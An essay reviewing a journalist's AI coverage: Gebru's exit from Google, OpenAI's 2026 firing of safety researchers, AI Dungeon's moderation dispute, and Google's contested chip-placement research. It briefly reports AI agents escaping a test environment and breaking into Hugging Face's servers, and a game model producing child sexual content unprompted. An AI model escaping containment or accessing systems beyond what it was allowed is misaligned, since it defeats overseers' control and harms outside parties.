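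Simonite's most useful new information was about Dean's exchange with Gebru in October 2020. Dean praised her warmly in her annual review and suggested that she help other teams bring language software into line with Google's AI principles. When Gebru mentioned the draft paper in her answer, he replied that it wasn't his area but that he would learn from reading it. In his December email to staff, Dean complained about the single day's notice and didn't mention his praise for Gebru or that he had welcomed the draft a few weeks earlier. He didn't contradict himself, because the paper was still a draft in October.

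Simonite described seven contributors to the paper, five of them at Google, which agrees with other evidence. Dean's email also implies five at Google, and Bender (2022) named seven people in all in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Kahn, however, had counted six. The published paper lists only four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a thin disguise for Mitchell. The three missing people are presumably the other Google researchers, which fits the company's demand that its employees' names be removed.

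Simonite didn't find out who decided to stop the paper, or why. He also couldn't explain why Google ejected Gebru so suddenly over resistance he thought was predictable. These are large gaps in an article billed as an account of what really happened, but he admitted them.

Liberman thought the feature was worth reading, but he noted that Simonite seemed to have relied mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's accounts and that there might be more to say. He found the paper so bland that he couldn't see why publishing it would have hurt Google. The affair looked to him like self-inflicted harm at best and a sign of serious internal problems at worst.

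His readers disagreed at length. One, Seth, complained that Simonite showed little sympathy for Google employees who feared being called racist or sexist for making a technical criticism. He also argued that employers commonly treat a threat to leave over a paper as a resignation. Another reader, AG, answered that Google's managers had offered no compelling technical case against Gebru. Seth said he had no inside information, and the exchange is better evidence of how people received the article than of what happened at Google.

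The complaint about balance is partly fair, since even the word "ousted" in the headline reflects Gebru's version. But Simonite did report Google's explanation that it withheld the criticisms because managers feared she would spread them around the company. Google had also made balance difficult in December by declining to comment on her departure and referring reporters to Dean's email.

### Critics inside AI companies in 2026

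Gebru launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after Google cut off her account. It studies how AI affects marginalised groups, particularly in Africa and among African immigrants in the United States. In September 2026 she was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, for challenging concentrated power in AI. Researchers at an independent institute don't need a technology company's permission to publish, but they usually can't examine its unreleased models, so they can't replace critics inside the company.

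Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company Mitchell had joined after Google. OpenAI had asked METR for an independent inquiry, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

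OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but didn't disclose what they were.

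Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI models open to monitoring, and believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang said the company's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to the press about a new model that was supposedly harder to monitor.

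Their account is more specific than OpenAI's, which counts slightly in its favour because specific claims are easier to disprove. But they have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct, and a company may have legal reasons to keep quiet about former staff. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar lapses when they had raised no safety concerns, but outsiders can't tell.

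Neither company banned criticism outright. Dean pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues, and OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. In both cases, the trouble arose over procedures that were unclear or, at OpenAI, still changing. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. They asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, much as Gebru had asked Google to explain how it reviewed her paper.

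## How did he cover the research and products of AI companies?

In 2021 Simonite reported that players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on an OpenAI language model, were using it to produce sexual stories about children. Later accounts support the report, though the game's maker has since admitted that the training data caused part of the problem. In 2022 he covered Google's dismissal of Satrajit Chatterjee, who had challenged the company's research on designing chips with AI. Independent accounts do not describe what Simonite wrote about Chatterjee. Outside tests have since supported much of the technical criticism of the research.

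### AI Dungeon

In AI Dungeon, a player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. The start-up Latitude launched the game in late 2019 and had more than a million players six weeks later, according to Utah Business. By 2021 the game ran on GPT-3, which Latitude accessed through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could monitor how people used the model and cut off the game's access to it.

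AI Dungeon's model continues whatever story it receives, whereas a conventional game contains only the scenes its programmers wrote. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Utah Business that with AI "you start out with everything possible" and then have to work out how to add constraints. Players therefore needed no technical trick to get prohibited material. If someone typed the beginning of a sexual scene involving a child, the model could continue it.

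According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Simonite reported that a new OpenAI monitoring system had found players doing this, and that some of the disturbing content came from the AI itself. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired in a statement that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude gives a different account of how this began, saying it noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself. Both accounts could be true if Latitude noticed the published stories and OpenAI's system picked up others. OpenAI then gave Latitude a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence, and Latitude built its own.

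Latitude switched the filter on in late April 2021 without telling players, who soon found that it blocked harmless text. One player set it off by mentioning an eight-year-old laptop. Another, playing a mother, couldn't hug her children goodbye before work, according to Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. Latitude also banned some players automatically and later admitted that some of those bans were mistakes.

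Many players accepted the ban on sexual content involving children but objected to Latitude's staff reading private stories. If the filter correctly flagged a story, a moderator might then read the player's other stories. One player told Vice that she used the game to work through her experience of sexual assault as a child. Players had another reason to worry about privacy because a security researcher had just used a flaw to access the game's stored text. The researcher estimated from it that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit.

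Latitude later admitted that the game sometimes wrote prohibited scenes unasked because its model had learned from unsafe data, and that players had been banned for text they hadn't written. Players found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to give the model extra training for the game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe data.

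In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and agreed with OpenAI that Latitude's own models would handle any request that OpenAI's filter flagged. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* sets out its later policy of never moderating unpublished single-player stories. Instead, the software generates several continuations and shows the player one that passes a filter. This design is better because it restrains the model without treating every bad output as the player's offence.

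Altman had also told Wired that this was "not the future for AI that any of us want", but such material still appeared on other companies' services. *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) found more than 500 role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse on a site called Chub AI. The site's chat service used Llama 2, a model that Meta lets developers download and run themselves. OpenAI could force Latitude to act within days because the game depended on OpenAI's servers, but Meta does not have that control over a site that runs its own copy.

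OpenAI has since relaxed its position on sexual content for adults. In October 2025 it said it would allow erotica in ChatGPT, and Altman defended the decision by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

### How Google's software placed chip components

Chatterjee's dispute with Google concerned macros, the large blocks on a chip such as memory arrays and processor cores. Engineers have to decide where to put each one. A poor layout needs longer wires, which can slow the chip and waste power, and there are too many possible layouts to try them all.

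In June 2021 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie announced in the journal Nature that its software could produce layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. It put the macros on a grid one at a time. A separate procedure then positioned the small components around them, and the program received a score for the finished layout. In the version that outside researchers later tested, the score was

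cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion,

where each term is an estimate and a lower cost is better. Over many layouts, the program learned to make choices that led to lower costs. Google's researchers could also pre-train it on other chip designs, so that it started a new one with some experience.

An older method, simulated annealing, needs no training. It starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement. It also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one, but it accepts fewer of these as the run goes on. The dispute was largely about whether Google's program beat this method and the commercial tools that chip designers already used.

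### Chatterjee's dismissal

Chatterjee had a doctorate in automated chip design and managed a Google team that assessed whether the software could become a product. In his sworn complaint, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023), he says that his team's tests in 2020 showed that commercial tools were competitive. Google's software won on 13 of 20 designs, but its developers had used eight different variants to get those wins, while the commercial tools ran on default settings. About a third of one commercial tool's runs failed, and the Google team counted the failures as losses. In March 2021, another internal study found that annealing matched reinforcement learning on most designs and beat it on crowded ones. A member of the software's team reproduced the result.

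Chatterjee also alleges that Google misled a chip-software company with which it was negotiating a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million. His complaint quotes an email in which Goldie suggested telling the company that Google didn't want to turn the software into a product yet, from which the company would infer that Google's software wasn't much better than its own. Chatterjee considered this deceptive. It could also have been a tactful way of admitting that the software wasn't much better, and in the same email Goldie advised against claiming that it would work on other kinds of chip.

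Eli Collins, a Google vice president, wrote in November 2020 that he saw no cheating, only researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them. He described Chatterjee as "a skeptical researcher" with rational worries. Five months later, Collins gave Chatterjee a written warning that accused him of making "uncredible claims" of fraud in an unprofessional way.

Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a paper, *Stronger Baselines*, comparing the software with older methods. Google refused to publish it, saying it fell short of the company's standards, as it had said of Gebru's paper. Chatterjee alleges that the Nature paper never went through publication review. He also objected that the chair of the committee that rejected his paper reported to Dean, who co-wrote the Nature paper. When he said he would take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board, Google fired him.

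Goldie told The New York Times that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). Chatterjee's lawyer denied the accusation. Google said only that Chatterjee had been "terminated with cause", according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*.

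Google later argued in court that the fraud claims were really "a disagreement between scientists" about chip design. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to throw out the case because a personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The ruling did not establish that Google had committed fraud or punished Chatterjee for alleging it.

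### Was the software better?

*Stronger Baselines* leaked in 2022. It reported that RePlAce, an academic program, used about 100,000 times less computing than reinforcement learning and produced 26% better wire length. It also reported that six hours of annealing beat Google's method, which had 48 hours of pre-training and six more hours on the design itself.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran the main outside test in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. According to Chatterjee's complaint, one of these researchers had reviewed the Nature paper and written that its results "seem magical". In the first version of their paper, they also found that older methods did better.

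*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) replied that the critics hadn't run the method as *Nature* described it. It said they had skipped pre-training, stopped before the program finished learning and tested it on outdated kinds of chip. They had also used half as many graphics processors and a twentieth as many programs to try out layouts for it to learn from. The objection about pre-training was especially serious, because learning from experience was supposed to be the method's advantage.

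Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the work, in a version updated to November 2025. They used the pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training and added more modern designs. They also ran 256 layout-testing programs instead of 26. Google had used 512, but its engineers wrote that extra ones only speed up the training. On the one test design Google has released, the critics got a better score from Google's software than Google had published, which suggests they ran it properly. Annealing still scored slightly better on that design, with about 14% less wire.

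The table shows their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older manufacturing technology. The computing column counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

| Method | Cost score (lower is better) | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pre-trained model | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 896 |
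| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 0.3 |
| Commercial tool (Cadence) | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | – |

The human experts had the worst score but used 22% less wire than Google's model. The score is therefore a poor guide to the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues checked this on 30 layouts of another design, using a measure on which 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The score's agreement was 0.40 with wire length and below 0.1 with the two measures of timing. A program that learns from this score can improve its score without producing a much better chip. Annealing has the same weakness because it uses the same score.

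Google's pre-trained model did poorly on BlackParrot. Across nine combinations of design and technology, the commercial tool used the least wire in eight, and annealing used less wire than Google's model in seven. But Google's model beat annealing on timing in most of the nine, and on Ariane, the smallest design, it also beat the commercial tool on timing in two of the three technologies.

Google's remaining defence is that its engineers use the method on real chips. Goldie and colleagues say it has contributed to advanced chips across Alphabet and that outside chipmakers have extended it. Such use shows the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. Google's model learned from 20 blocks of the company's own AI chips, so it may do better on the next Google chip than on an academic design, but outsiders can't test this without Google's designs.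 The broader claim that reinforcement learning places components better than existing methods looks wrong on the public evidence.

That doesn't show that Chatterjee was right about fraud, because fraud would require Google's researchers to have known they were misleading people. Collins's description of excited researchers who may have hyped early results fits the technical evidence just as well.

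### What reporters could check

When the dismissal became public in May 2022, two Google workers confirmed to Reuters that the leaked draft was authentic, though this did not establish that its results were correct. Patrick Madden, a chip-design specialist at Binghamton University, told Reuters he had never before seen a paper that lacked a good comparison point. Google answered that the comparison with a human was more relevant and that software licences had prevented it from mentioning some tests.

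A reporter could therefore show that Google hadn't published enough to support its claim, but not that the claim was false. Specialists needed years to get further, and in November 2025 two important parts of Google's code were still hidden, including the part that calculates the score.

Chatterjee's lawsuit made public internal emails and the text of his warning, which Google was unlikely to give a journalist. But a plaintiff chooses what to quote, and even a sworn complaint can contain mistakes. Chatterjee's complaint says that Google fired him on 23 May 2022, more than two weeks after he sued over the firing; press accounts put it in March. It also says that Google's first paper on the method did not compare it with simulated annealing, but *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes that comparison. These errors don't undermine his main allegations, but they are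 a reason to check his other claims against the original documents.

AI Dungeon's players could test the filter themselves, and they posted screenshots of its mistakes. Outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI's monitoring had found or how many players were involved. Latitude wasn't free to tell them, because OpenAI had to approve all its communications at the time, according to AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*. In May 2021 a contractor labelling text for OpenAI posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the text without its knowledge, and that waiting for OpenAI's permission was one reason it took so long to tell the players. Latitude published its fuller account only after it had changed suppliers, when it also had a reason to blame OpenAI.
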